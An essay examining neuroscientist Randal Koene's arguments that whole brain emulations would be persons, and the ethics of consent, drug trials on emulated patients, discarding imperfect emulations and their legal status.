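# Randal Koene on the ethics and legal status of emulated minds

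## Who Randal Koene is and why he thinks an emulated mind would be a person

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is the proposal to measure a particular brain and build a working computer model of it, detailed enough to reproduce its owner's mind. Nobody has yet done this for any animal. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and neural engineer, proposed the term in 2000 and has worked towards the goal since the 1990s. He expects a successful emulation of a human being to be aware of itself and to keep the original person's humour and empathy. If he is right, an emulation would be someone a researcher or company could wrong. His reasons are spread across interviews, a co-written paper, a workshop abstract and his foundation's newsletter, and he mostly leaves readers to draw the moral conclusion themselves.

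Koene traces his interest in the subject to the age of 13, when he read Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars*, in which a central computer stores the citizens in memory banks and rebuilds them. He told Vice in an undated interview that the book made him see information as what sets people and their thoughts apart from the general drift into disorder. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists a master's degree in electrical engineering from Delft, a doctorate in computational neuroscience from McGill University and a research professorship at Boston University. In 2007 Koene took part in the Oxford workshop that led to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a survey Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a year later. He and Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in 2010. It is now a non-profit foundation in California that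 carries out and promotes research on brain emulation. Koene calls the goal a "substrate-independent mind", meaning one that can run on more than one kind of physical hardware, including the brain.

### What an emulation is and how far researchers have got

People in the field distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original for the same inputs. An emulation has to do so by reproducing the original's inner workings, down to some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was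 none.

How much detail an emulation needs depends on its purpose. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) gives the example of a Commodore 64 emulator, which copies the old home computer's instruction set and timing closely enough to run its software unchanged. The foundation adds that for "uploading" a person, some criteria of success may not show in outward behaviour.

The field is still far from such a test, by the foundation's own account. Carboncopies (2025) wrote in its December 2025 newsletter that there is "currently no validated working model of any brain", including those of animals with a few hundred neurons. Koene had made a stronger claim in the Vice interview, where he said that someone had already uploaded a worm's mind. Researchers do have complete wiring diagrams of the nervous systems of a roundworm and a fruit fly. The largest mapped piece of mouse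 brain that Zanichelli and colleagues report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is similar, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recording neural activity is harder than tracing wiring. No team has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously, and without such recordings a wiring diagram leaves much about a model's behaviour undetermined.

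In March 2026 Eon Systems set off a public argument with a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result. The team connected an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to an existing virtual body. A few of the model's output neurons steer controllers that had already been trained separately to walk like a fly, and hunger, learning and hormones are largely missing. The Carboncopies foundation objected that such a body can turn almost any signal, even random noise, into fly-like movement. For an emulation of a person, the foundation wants the internal states to correspond as well, because a different mechanism could produce the same behaviour.

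### From mechanism to moral claim

Koene explained the core of his case to Vice. He says the brain is a mechanism and neuroscientists are "99.9%" convinced of it (a figure of speech, since he cites no survey). In his view, everything people experience, including self-awareness, comes from how that mechanism works: "An experience is a mechanism, a processing happening inside your brain." He concludes that a copy of all the processing will be self-aware. He says the same of humour and empathy, which he regards as particular ways of processing activity, much like a concert pianist's way of playing Beethoven.

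The interview does not go on to discuss morality. To conclude that an aware copy has the same claim to moral consideration as the original, one needs the further premise that moral status (the standing of a being whom others can wrong for its own sake) comes from having a mind of this kind and does not require living tissue. That premise is a reconstruction, although a sentence about a "claim to human rights" in a journal article Koene co-wrote in 2025 comes close to it. Anyone who grants that the copy remembers, makes plans and can suffer will find it hard to deny it moral status because of its hardware. Koene's earlier step is more contested. He moves from the brain being a mechanism to experience being nothing more than what the mechanism does, a view philosophers call functionalism. One can accept that brains are entirely physical machines and still think that experience depends on what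 the machine is made of. Koene told Vice that he "believes" the functionalist claim and offered no separate argument for it.

Muehlhauser asked Koene which of the assumptions in the Oxford roadmap he accepted. Koene accepted physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical, on the understanding that the mind's functions can run on different substrates. His evidence was that patients sometimes recover an ability after brain damage because another part of the brain learns to carry it out. That is some evidence that a function doesn't depend on the particular cells that used to perform it. But the function has only moved from one piece of living brain to another, so these cases don't test whether it could run on silicon.

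Koene also accepted computability, the assumption that a computer can reproduce what the brain does, "at the level that we are interested in". He pointed out that no copy is infinitely precise, yet digital audio still captures what listeners want from music. He also thinks the brain has ways of keeping its activity predictable, such as firing in bursts and having groups of neurons carry the same signal, so that its regions can interpret one another's signals. The audio comparison supports his case less well for consciousness than for behaviour, because a listener can compare a recording with the concert, but nobody can compare the emulation's experience with the original's from outside.

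Koene answered "Yes-ish" to scale separation, the assumption that detail below some level can be left out. Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, suggested to him that the timing and pattern of nerve impulses may often be enough. He expected emulators to need finer detail in some places, such as to distinguish kinds of synaptic receptor, and he labelled all of this "strictly a hunch!". His general method is to draw a box around a piece of brain, decide which signals going in and out matter, and find the function that turns the inputs into the outputs. With a computer chip, he said, one would track the ones and zeros and ignore the heat. Engineers know they can ignore the heat because they know what the chip is meant to do, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which signals in a brain matter for feeling.

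Muehlhauser had also defined WBE as an emulation that could fill the original's social role, expressly to set aside consciousness and personal identity. Koene's answers therefore support the claim that engineers could build something that acts like a particular person, but give much weaker support to the claim that it would be aware.

### Can a computer do what a brain does?

Muehlhauser also asked Koene about an objection from the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, who holds that no computer can emulate a brain because the most important features of consciousness come from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". Koene called this "a bit of a wild claim without actual evidence". He said that neuroscientists, including Nicolelis, use computer models all the time and ask for more faithful ones, and that anyone who demands atomic precision would have to say that a PC cannot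 emulate a Mac. He also asked how Nicolelis would know that it matters whether the interacting parts are cells or components of an emulation.

Koene has the stronger argument on the narrow point, because a system can be unpredictable and still computable. A computer can calculate a chaotic system step by step even when nobody can forecast what a real one will do next month. An emulation might soon diverge from what its original would have done, but so might the original after a small change in circumstances. Koene's closing question also applies to his own position, because he has not shown that the difference between cells and components is irrelevant to consciousness, even if Nicolelis cannot show that it matters.

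The philosopher Johannes Brinz (2026) states the worry more precisely in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, though he is not writing about Koene. A simple model of a forest fire is a grid in which each square is empty, a tree or a burning tree, and a tree catches fire when a neighbour burns. A laptop running the model simulates a fire because the charges in its memory map onto the squares of the grid, but it shares only a mathematical structure with the fire. If matches are laid out on a chessboard so that each one lights the next, Brinz counts them as a duplicate of the fire relative to that model, because the matches really burn and heat spreads between them. On the brain model he examines, a duplicate of the brain would need parts with the electrical properties of neurons, ion transport, and synapses that respond to dopamine.

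An ordinary digital computer still fails when Brinz loosens his criteria to allow for the view that only the brain's computations matter and that those can run on anything. The computer stores an artificial neuron's activity as a string of binary digits, so when the activity rises by half, no voltage rises by half. The memory cells that represent two connected neurons also have no closer causal connection than those that represent two unconnected ones. Analog chips could meet the looser criteria for small networks if they store connection strengths as physical resistances. Brinz takes no position on consciousness, and he accepts that duplicating neural computations may be enough for many mental abilities.

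This bears on the definition of emulation, which requires the same internal causal dynamics as the brain's. If Brinz is right, brain-emulation software on a conventional computer represents those dynamics without having them. A defender of Koene could answer that only causal organisation at the level of the software matters. Brinz considers a version of that answer, on which a simulation contains real "virtual" neurons, and rejects it partly because the same calculation could equally describe trees catching fire or patients catching a disease. Koene could also concede the point about hardware without giving up much. He told Muehlhauser that engineers would design efficient processors for the brain's functions once they knew them, "neuromorphic if you like". An emulated person might then need special chips, so a "substrate-independent mind" would depend on its hardware more than the term suggests.

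In *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think*, published on the Carboncopies website, Michael Ulrich replies to an older form of the objection, that simulated fire burns no wood. He argues that a simulated visual system that recognises faces really does recognise them, and can unlock a door for the right person. This argument works for recognition because the useful product of recognition is information. When Ulrich turns to consciousness, he begins by assuming that it is physically an arrangement of electrical spikes, which is what the critics doubt.

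### An emulation that feels nothing

Koene's foundation worries about an emulation that behaves exactly like the patient but has no experience, which philosophers call a zombie. This would be a medical disaster that nobody could detect. A journal club at the foundation spent much of 2025 on theories of consciousness, and at the end Koene presented a model that draws on the club's reading, the Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation, or TACT. The newsletter describes TACT in an unsigned summary, so the wording may not be his.

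According to that summary in Carboncopies, people never have access to pure experience, only to the brain's reports of it, such as a note in working memory that "I experienced X". The brain builds a model of the world from sparse and noisy input, and inside it a model of the self. People are aware of what is in these models but not of the processes that make them, so the self seems to be a basic fact, though it is a constructed reference point. On this theory, a first-person point of view must therefore arise in any system that has a consciously accessible model of the world, a learned model of itself within it, and relations that tie everything else to that self-model. It follows that a faithful emulation could not be a zombie.

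By the summary's own account, TACT does not explain the fine-grained character of particular experiences. This is a serious gap for ethics, because the painfulness of pain is part of that character. The starting point is also a problem, because a zombie would, by definition, make the same internal reports as the person and insist just as firmly on having an inner life. TACT may well explain why a system organised in this way reports a first-person view. To conclude that the system also has one, a reader must already accept that experience consists in this kind of organisation, and the first condition on the list, a "consciously accessible" model, comes close to presupposing it.

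### Copies and continuity

Whether an emulation is a person is a separate question from whether it is the same person as the original, and Koene's views on the second question have shifted. According to a written summary of a December 2011 video interview, he said he had long been undecided about continuity. The philosopher Max More's dissertation had recently given him a more nuanced view of the self, and he now thought the details of an uploading procedure, especially any disruption it causes, might well matter.

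Ulrich's *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy* illustrates the copy problem with a man who has his brain scanned without harm. The next day, a robot with an emulation of his brain stands beside him. The robot goes off into space and gets better bodies over the years, while the man grows old and frail. Before the scan, he believed that he was nothing more than his mental information. On that view he should be content that "he" is thriving in space, but he finds that he isn't.

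Koene took a firmer line in a paper with Keith Wiley, *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015). Many people think that a patient would survive having their neurons replaced one at a time with artificial equivalents, but would not survive a scan that destroys the brain and is followed by a rebuild. Wiley and Koene ask the reader to imagine speeding up the replacement until it happens all at once, which amounts to scanning and copying. If slow replacement preserves the person and copying does not, survival must fail at some speed in between, and they find no defensible place to put that limit. They conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does. A reader who is sure that copying is death can therefore accept the argument and reject gradual replacement too.

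The argument also relies heavily on the missing threshold, but two things can differ without one, as a full head of hair differs from a bald head even though no particular hair makes the difference. A review on a philosophy blog, Conscious Entities' *Mind uploading does speed matter* (2015), suggests that the real difference is interruption. New neurons join a process that is already running, while a scan stops the process and starts another, as if someone replayed a computer game move for move. The reviewer then doubts this too, since a person whose brain fell silent in an icy accident and later recovered would surely be the same person. Conscious Entities reports that, if the original survives, Wiley and Koene are willing to say that one identity can split in two.

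In the abstract of *From Structure to Self*, a workshop paper from January 2025, Koene (2025) writes that the concept of WBE assumes "psychological causal continuity". This means that the later person's memories, character and intentions must develop from the earlier person's through an unbroken chain of causes. He cites Derek Parfit, who argued that this kind of continuity matters more than strict identity, and Thomas Metzinger, who regards the self as a model that the brain makes. The abstract still lists the copy problem among the key issues, along with the discarding of imperfect emulations.

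The emulation's moral standing does not depend on the problem of continuity. Even if the robot in Ulrich's story is only the man's twin, it remembers his childhood and may be able to suffer. Continuity matters for the patient who agrees to a destructive scan, because it determines whether the procedure saves him or kills him and puts someone else in his place.

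## Testing treatments on emulated patients: rights and consent

On 3 October 2009 Koene told a conference audience in New York that brain emulations would let doctors try treatments they would not want to risk on real people. When he took questions, someone asked why emulated people should not have the same right as anyone else not to be experimented on. Koene answered that he did not see why they shouldn't have that right. The questioner called the answer perfect and the audience applauded.

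This account comes from a live report on Futurisms, a blog run by The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society. The post doesn't name the event, but The New Atlantis was covering the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI and related technologies, where Koene spoke third that morning. The reporter was almost certainly Ari Schulman, since The New Atlantis (2010) announced the following year that he would be live-blogging "for us again" at another event.

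Schulman was paraphrasing as he listened. He was also unsympathetic, and called the first part of the talk "boilerplate". At one point he wrote that he might have missed something, then worked out that Koene wanted emulations for testing devices that would modify the brain. His post therefore gives only the gist of Koene's answer.

The proposal about treatments was a small part of a talk about mortality. Koene described medicine as "whack-a-mole" against the many forms of biological decline, and argued that the only real solution is to stop depending on a single substrate. People would copy the information in their minds and keep backups in several places.

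### Do equal rights rule out the tests?

Schulman thought Koene had contradicted himself without noticing. Koene had just said it was better to experiment on the emulation than on the human, but now he seemed to accept that there was no ethical difference between them. If the two are moral equals, moving a dangerous trial from the human to the emulation only changes which patient is put at risk.

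The objection depends on slightly more than Koene conceded. By Schulman's own account, Koene granted emulated people a right not to be experimented on. In ordinary medicine, that means a right not to be experimented on without consent, and volunteers in drug trials still have that right. If two people have the same right but face different risks, it may be reasonable to ask only one of them to volunteer. Koene therefore needs a reason to think a bad treatment would do less harm to an emulated patient.

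An unsigned note at the foot of Schulman's post gives one: "If damage is done, you can back out / undo." According to the note, this was part of Koene's answer at the talk. The note is probably a reader's comment, since readers' remarks also follow the closing post published the same day (The New Atlantis, 2009). Nobody has identified the writer, and Schulman's own summary of the answer omits the point.

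The reply fits the rest of the talk, in which Koene recommended backups as protection against accidents and death. A backup would protect an emulated patient from a bad drug in the same way, so anyone who believes a backup would save his own life should accept that it would save the patient's. But if the backup is a different person, the drug killed the patient and the researchers then started up a replacement.

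Koene could also avoid the objection by testing on something less than a person. Danaylov (2012), in *Randal Koene on the Ethics of Mind Uploading*, describes a "Virtual Brain Laboratory" that Koene's group was building from software for simulating the growth of neural circuits. It was meant to give researchers and clinicians computational tools like those aerospace engineers have. Testing an electrode on a simulated patch of tissue is unlikely to wrong anyone.

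That works less well for a drug against depression or chronic pain, because researchers would need to know how the patient feels on the drug, and only an emulation with feelings could tell them. The more researchers can learn from such a test, the stronger the emulation's claim to protection. Carboncopies still holds both of the ideas that Schulman found in tension. In its December 2025 newsletter, it argues that a faithful emulation would be conscious and also proposes that clinicians use emulated brain models to explore treatments for Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy, depression and traumatic brain injury before they intervene in a patient's brain. "Emulated brain models" could mean something well short of a whole person, but it is hard to see how far short a model could fall and still be useful for depression in particular.

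### What restoring a saved state repairs

An invented case, not Koene's, shows how far the reply from reversibility holds. Researchers save the state of an emulated patient at nine o'clock and give her a simulated version of a trial drug. It damages her memory and leaves her in severe pain until ten. They repeat the test until they have run it 100 times, restoring the nine o'clock state and changing the dose each time.

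Restoring her undoes much of the harm, because the patient who carries on afterwards has an intact memory and no dread of the laboratory. Doctors avoid giving people untested drugs at high doses largely because of the risk of death or permanent disability, and the patient who carries on has escaped that risk. Koene therefore has an answer to Schulman on lasting harm, since an emulation could be a safer subject than the person it came from.

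The trial still produced 100 hours of pain, even though the patient remembers none of it. Wiping a patient's memory afterwards would not excuse a surgeon for operating without an anaesthetic. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, include both destruction and inflicted suffering among the wrongs that people might do to emulations. Saving an emulation's state gives it some protection against destruction but does not protect it from suffering.

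Easy restoration could even increase the suffering, because it removes a natural limit on experiments. A human volunteer injured by a drug is no longer a fresh subject, but the emulated patient can be restored to the nine o'clock state before every run. There may also be more than 100 runs. Anna Salamon, the summit's first speaker, said that anyone with digital access to a mind could test changes to it within minutes and try many variations, according to a rough transcript that another attendee, Bryan Bishop, posted online. Even if 100 identical runs would count as only one experience, these runs differ because the dose changes each time.

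It is harder to say what has happened to the patient as she was at ten o'clock. She had an hour of memories that nobody has now. She may have just lost that hour, as people do under heavy sedation, or someone who existed at ten o'clock may have stopped existing.

Changing the timing makes the second description more plausible. Suppose the researchers load the nine o'clock state onto 100 machines at once, give each copy a different dose and delete them all at ten. Each copy goes through exactly what one of the successive runs did, because no run in the original series affects the next. Yet this looks much more like creating 100 people and deleting them than like undoing damage. If Koene accepts that one identity can split in two, as a reviewer of his paper with Wiley reported, he should probably say that each copy is the patient. On that view, the researchers have ended 100 short branches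 of her life, although she also continues from the saved state.

How much that matters depends on how long the branches last. Most people might accept losing an hour if they otherwise carried on. But a treatment for Alzheimer's, a disease Koene's foundation names, might take years to show its effect. A fast computer could shorten the wait for the researchers, but the patient would still live through those years. By the end she might have new friends and plans, and she would have good reason to object to being restored to her state at the start of the trial. Reversibility is therefore less convincing the longer a trial lasts. The researchers could store the later version of her instead of overwriting it, but she would still have any damage the drug had done.

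### Who would have to agree

People volunteer for painful research, so an emulated patient might reasonably agree to some of this. *Singularity Summit* (Jata 2009), notes an attendee posted that same morning, suggests that consent came up in Koene's talk. The notes include the line "clonal trial and treatment" and a bracketed remark that "we'll play nice and give the emulated minds their chance for informed consent". They do not make clear whether Koene said this or the note-taker added it. If he did say it, his position was consistent: emulated people have the same right to refuse as anyone else, they have less to lose by agreeing, and researchers must ask for their consent.

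No later remark by Koene on whether emulations must consent to experiments has turned up, although he has often discussed the ethics of emulation. Shortly before the summit, Orban posted *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2009), a video conversation in which Koene talked about ethics and what he would do if he woke up as an emulated brain. Danaylov's list of topics for his 2012 interview with Koene includes multiple uploads and "intelligence rights". Koene was also a guest on Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018), a podcast episode on the ethical, social and legal challenges of uploading. A summary of another interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *The Ethics, Challenges, and Future of Whole Brain Emulation & AGI*, mentions equal access to AI and data ownership. These descriptions are short, and the conversations may cover more.

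The foundation has been more explicit about patients. Carboncopies lists "equitable access and informed consent for patients" among the subjects of the Ethics Framework it is developing. A patient here is presumably someone considering having their own brain emulated. That person's consent could cover the scan and the storage of the data, but it probably could not commit the emulation to drug trials. If the emulation is a different person, the original has no more authority over her than over a twin. If she is the same person, the original was making a promise on her own behalf, but medical research normally lets volunteers withdraw regardless of what they signed earlier, and the emulation would have that right too. Either way, the researchers would have to ask the emulation herself.

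Asking an emulated patient for consent would not always be straightforward. Alzheimer's disease and brain injuries can leave a patient unable to understand what a trial involves, and a faithful emulation would have the same difficulty. In a hospital, a relative might decide for the patient. The obvious person to decide for an emulation is the original patient, who knows the emulation better than anyone but also stands to benefit from the treatment.

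Restoration creates another problem because it can undo a refusal as well as an injury. If the emulation says no, the researchers can restore her to a moment before they asked, put the question differently, and repeat this until she says yes. She would remember only the last conversation. Her right to refuse would protect her very little unless a refusal still bound the researchers after they restored her.

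The repeated trial also raises the question of whether she can consent once for all 100 runs. Suppose she agrees just before nine and the researchers then save her state. In every run she remembers agreeing and faces a single hour of pain. One agreement might be enough, provided the researchers have told her that the version of her who goes through the hour will not continue.

Suppose that in the twelfth run she begs them to stop after ten minutes, and they do. At the start of the thirteenth she is as willing as ever, because she knows nothing about it. The researchers know that someone with her exact memories and character has just found the drug unbearable. Her consent is hardly informed if they keep that from her. If they tell her, she no longer starts the run in the same state, and the experiment loses some of the repeatability that made an emulation attractive as a test subject. Neither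 Koene nor his foundation appears to have addressed consent by restored versions of a patient.

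## What is owed to the imperfect emulations made along the way

The emulated patient in a drug trial would already match the person she came from, but engineers would probably not achieve that match on the first attempt. They would build several versions from the same brain data, test them, keep the best and stop the rest, which is a form of what modellers call model selection. In the abstract of his paper for the January 2025 workshop in Stockholm, Koene lists "the ethical implications of discarding imperfect emulations" among the field's key issues.

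The abstract doesn't spell out those implications. It links to a draft for comment, but no copy has turned up. The abstract also claims that basic choices in the philosophy of mind determine whether a method of emulation ensures survival "without causing harm or suffering". That is plausible for survival, but people can decide how cautious to be about suffering before they settle what a mind is.

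### Why early versions would be faulty

Koene and his Carboncopies colleague Charl Linssen describe where the faults would come from in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025). They assume that emulation will work and ask what engineers would have to give up to make it practical. One choice is how much biological detail to include. The 2008 Oxford roadmap considered eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules to whole populations of neurons described by a single equation. A more detailed model should resemble the original more closely, but it needs more measurements, and the time it takes to fit the model to the data rises steeply with the number of interacting variables.

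Other faults would come from reading the scan. When researchers reconstructed the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had missed some synapses, the connections between neurons. If synapses hold memories, an emulation with such gaps could wake with some of the person's memories missing or distorted. Longer processing would catch more of the missing synapses, but with diminishing returns, so someone would have to decide when to stop.

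Running the model also adds errors. A computer simulates a brain in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. If the steps are too long, neurons start to fire in unison when they shouldn't. Engineers can also save memory and power by storing each number less precisely, for example with 8 bits instead of the usual 64. Linssen and Koene warn that effects too subtle to notice individually could interact. They also say that emulations that save computing resources in these ways might make emulated people prone to mental disorders, including kinds "not found in nature".

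Some faults might take a long time to show. In slides posted as Lifeboat Foundation's *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation (slides)* (2025), another speaker at the Stockholm workshop stressed that biological processes beyond ordinary electrical signalling may shape experience over milliseconds to years. An emulation that left out the slower processes could pass a week of tests and still go wrong in its second year.

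Koene had noticed part of the ethical problem much earlier. In *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (2006), he wrote that choosing which brain functions to reproduce may make the artificial version of a patient's mind differ from the original. He thought such a procedure could still be better than disability or death. That gives a dying patient a good reason to accept a flawed emulation, but it doesn't justify making flawed versions that nobody intends to keep.

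### Testing a candidate means running it

Linssen and Koene use "fidelity" to mean how closely an emulation matches the person it came from, and they propose two groups of tests to measure it. One group examines the simulated network's activity: how often neurons fire, how the intervals between their impulses vary, which neurons fire together, and how the network responds to a stimulus.

The other group examines cognition and behaviour, mostly with tests that psychologists already give to people. The emulation might find its way through a maze, rotate a shape in its mind, or name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. Testers could also ask about private memories or check the person's professional skills. The emulation's scores should match the original person's, even where those are low, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

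Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an emulation's fidelity. Researchers have no standard set and don't know which tests overlap, what is missing or what score would be good enough. They also can't yet interpret most patterns of nerve impulses. Being uploaded might itself change someone's personality and goals, which would make it harder to compare the emulation with the original. Linssen and Koene see this as a reason to run the first tests straight after the upload.

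Their list raises a further difficulty that they don't spell out. Engineers can check a model's wiring diagram against a scan while the model is switched off, but they have to run it to ask about its childhood. On Koene's view of the mind, a model that can answer may already be someone. Many of the tests of whether a version is good enough to keep can therefore begin only once it may be wrong to discard it. Linssen and Koene recommend comparing versions with different time steps and numerical precision because such versions are easy to run, but they don't discuss what happens to them afterwards.

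Fidelity doesn't measure moral status either. An emulation who has forgotten his wife and lost his sense of humour would score badly on fidelity, yet he could be as capable of suffering as one who scored well. Linssen and Koene recognise that moral status would need its own tests, and they call designing them a task of "grave importance". But they report no agreement on what to test for. Proposals include consciousness, self-awareness, self-motivated activity and an understanding of oneself as continuing through time.

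### Twenty candidates from one scan

Suppose a dying man agrees to a scan that destroys his brain. Engineers build 20 candidate emulations from the data, each with different settings, and run them for a week. Five never produce coherent activity. Ten wake up impaired: some have lost decades of memories, some can't follow a conversation, and a few are terrified the whole time. Another four are nearly as good as the best one, which the engineers keep. They have to decide what to do with the other 19.

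| Assumption about the 19 | Delete them | Archive them | Repair them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None has moral status | Wrongs none of them | Costs only storage | A purely technical choice |
| Those above some threshold have it | Wrongs those above it, if testers can tell which they are | Leaves time to find out | May carry a candidate over the threshold |
| All have it | Ends 19 beings who matter | Stops any suffering but leaves 19 lives on hold | Resembles medical treatment, with similar risks |

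Koene can't easily adopt the first assumption. If the 19 don't matter because they are software, then the candidate the engineers kept doesn't matter either, and the man died in the scanner. A threshold for moral status is more plausible, and the five incoherent candidates may well fall below it. A threshold that separates the kept candidate from the four near misses is much harder to defend, because being slightly slower at rotating shapes doesn't change anyone's moral status.

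The ten impaired candidates are harder to judge. One approach comes from the Oxford philosopher Anders Sandberg (2014), who proposes in *Ethics of brain emulations* that the treatment of emulated animals be judged by analogy with real ones. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* reports, he would assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He applies similar reasoning to people. If doctors may not end the life of a human patient in some condition, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition.

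Sandberg saw that this could leave laboratories with many emulated "patients" who use a lot of resources, contribute nothing to better technology and have no real hope of a cure. He still told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people would have a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations. His rule works best when an emulation can be compared with a biological patient, so it gives less guidance for one with a disorder that no living brain has had.

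For the terrified candidates, being kept running may be worse than being stopped. Sandberg told Gizmodo that emulations might hold rights and yet have "existences not worth experiencing", or be unable to express their wishes. Archiving looks attractive because a stopped emulation presumably feels nothing and the engineers can still reverse the decision. But Bradley and Saad ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the saved versions. Archived candidates are also no better off than deleted ones if nobody ever intends to reopen the archive.

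Repair is the closest option to ordinary medicine. Adding synapses that the software had missed could give a candidate back memories he should have had. But if the engineers replace all of his data with the winner's, they have deleted him and made a second copy of the winner. Successful repairs would leave several men with a claim to the same home and family, which gives the laboratory a motive not to attempt them.

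Bradley and Saad examine a harsher version of the problem through Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company makes from scans of thousands of people. Early on she has little coherent thought. Later she thinks like someone dreaming or in psychosis, and she thinks clearly only after further trial and error. The company deletes many versions along the way. Bradley and Saad argue that it can't call this self-defence, because the dysfunctional versions threatened nobody. They also argue that giving later versions a good life doesn't make up for the deletions, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger.

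They also argue that doubt about Emma's status doesn't remove the problem. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary human's below 1 per cent. If 1 per cent applied to all 19 discarded candidates, the expected number of deleted beings whose interests matter that much would be 0.19 for each patient, or 190 for 1,000 patients. That percentage is probably too high for the five incoherent candidates, whose minds are much less developed than Emma's eventually is. The risks are also linked, because if the doubt is whether any software can feel, the laboratories are likely to wrong nobody but have a small chance of wronging thousands.

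### What psychological continuity changes

A defender of model selection might say that Bradley and Saad's comparison with a stranger fails because all 20 candidates come from the same man. Koene assumes in his abstract that psychological continuity can preserve a person through emulation. On that view, the man survives through the selected candidate and loses only a week of memories when a near miss is stopped, much as happens when a saved state is restored after a short drug trial. Sandberg made a similar point to Live Science, describing "partial deaths" in which an emulation is destroyed and restored from a backup without its latest memories.

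This defence from continuity works best for the four near misses. A candidate who has lost 30 years of memories and has a different temperament has much less in common with the winner, so much less of him survives when he is stopped. The engineers therefore have a weaker defence for deleting bad copies, which are the ones they most want to delete.

As in the repeated drug trial, continuity doesn't excuse the suffering: the terrified candidates were afraid for a week, whoever they were.

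### Running fewer faulty minds

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose account of the self Koene draws on, would stop the work much earlier. In *Being No One*, quoted by Inverse, he complains that ethics committees fail to see that the first minimally conscious machines might have all kinds of deficits and experience them. In 2021 he called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks creating it. Under that rule, engineers could not run even the first of the 20 candidates. Bradley and Saad want to delay the development of such systems until people have resolved the ethical problems.

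Koene responded to worries about unintended consequences in general in his December 2011 video interview. According to a written summary, he said that fear of a bad outcome doesn't make inaction the best course, and that people who take the possible problems seriously should be the ones working on the technology. Careful engineers would probably make fewer suffering minds than careless ones, but his reply doesn't show that a careful programme would harm few enough emulations to be acceptable.

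Engineers could find many of their mistakes before they run an emulation of a whole human brain. Carboncopies is preparing a Brain Emulation Challenge that uses synthetic neural circuits instead of real brains. Its software grows a circuit, gives it a hidden function and produces the data that microscopes and electrodes would have recorded from it. Researchers try to rebuild the circuit from those data alone. Since the organisers know the original circuit and its function, they can show each team where its method failed.

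Carboncopies presents this as a way to validate methods, not as an ethical measure. It could still have ethical value, because a team that learns to avoid missing synapses by practicing on a small artificial circuit should need fewer human candidates later. The foundation cautions that success on synthetic circuits doesn't guarantee success on biological data. If the circuits ever became as large and complex as a human brain, they would raise the same moral question.

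Researchers could also reduce what the candidates can feel. Sandberg suggested giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. For a human candidate, this would invalidate part of the comparison with the original, who could feel pain. Bradley and Saad also point out that an unfinished emulation might spend much of its time in states unlike any normal human brain state, and neuroscientists could not be sure that it wasn't suffering in those states.

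The method Koene preferred in 2011 might avoid most of the problem. He hoped for a procedure on a living brain, and said that working piece by piece was more reliable than collecting all the data and rebuilding the brain in a single step. Recordings from the living brain would give engineers reference points for correcting each part. He preferred this method for engineering reasons, and in a 2015 paper he and Keith Wiley denied that gradual replacement is any better at preserving the person. Gradual replacement may still be better for the discarded versions, because engineers could test 20 models of one small region and throw away 19 without ever running 20 whole minds.

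Gradual replacement would move much of the risk to the patient, since a faulty part could damage his memory or change his character while he was awake. But he could tell the surgeons that something was wrong, and he would have agreed to the operation. With scan-and-copy, the people most at risk would be candidates who had no say in being made. Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* says that the question of who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing needs an answer before the technology matures. For the 19, that responsibility would have to begin in the laboratory, before any company had emulated customers.

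## Proposals for the legal status and governance of emulated people

According to the written summary of a December 2011 video interview, Koene said that many of the legal and ethical questions about emulated minds only look new. He said that people had long dealt with similar questions, and that old cases could show how to handle the new ones. He included the existence of several copies of one person, for which it is hard to think of a good precedent. Identical twins come closest, but they don't share memories of a single earlier life, so courts have not had to decide which twin owns the property bought during it.

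Koene was more worried about who would control the data. When the interviewer asked about worst cases, he described disputes over who owns the information that makes up a mind, and the risk of others manipulating it. He expected people to need privacy controls and feared an arms race against those who misused the technology. His April 2012 interview with Danaylov also covered legal frameworks and access to uploading, but the published description doesn't give his answers.

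### What Linssen and Koene propose

Koene discusses the law in most detail at the end of his 2025 article with Charl Linssen, to which both contributed ideas and writing. Linssen and Koene set aside doubts about feasibility, consciousness and identity, so their proposals are about what the law should do if emulation works. They write that an emulated individual would "potentially" have "a claim to human rights". The qualification matters because researchers have yet to agree on a test for moral status, and Linssen and Koene don't discuss what rights an emulated person would have until they do. Sandberg's rule of giving an emulation the benefit of the doubt would at least protect that person in the meantime.

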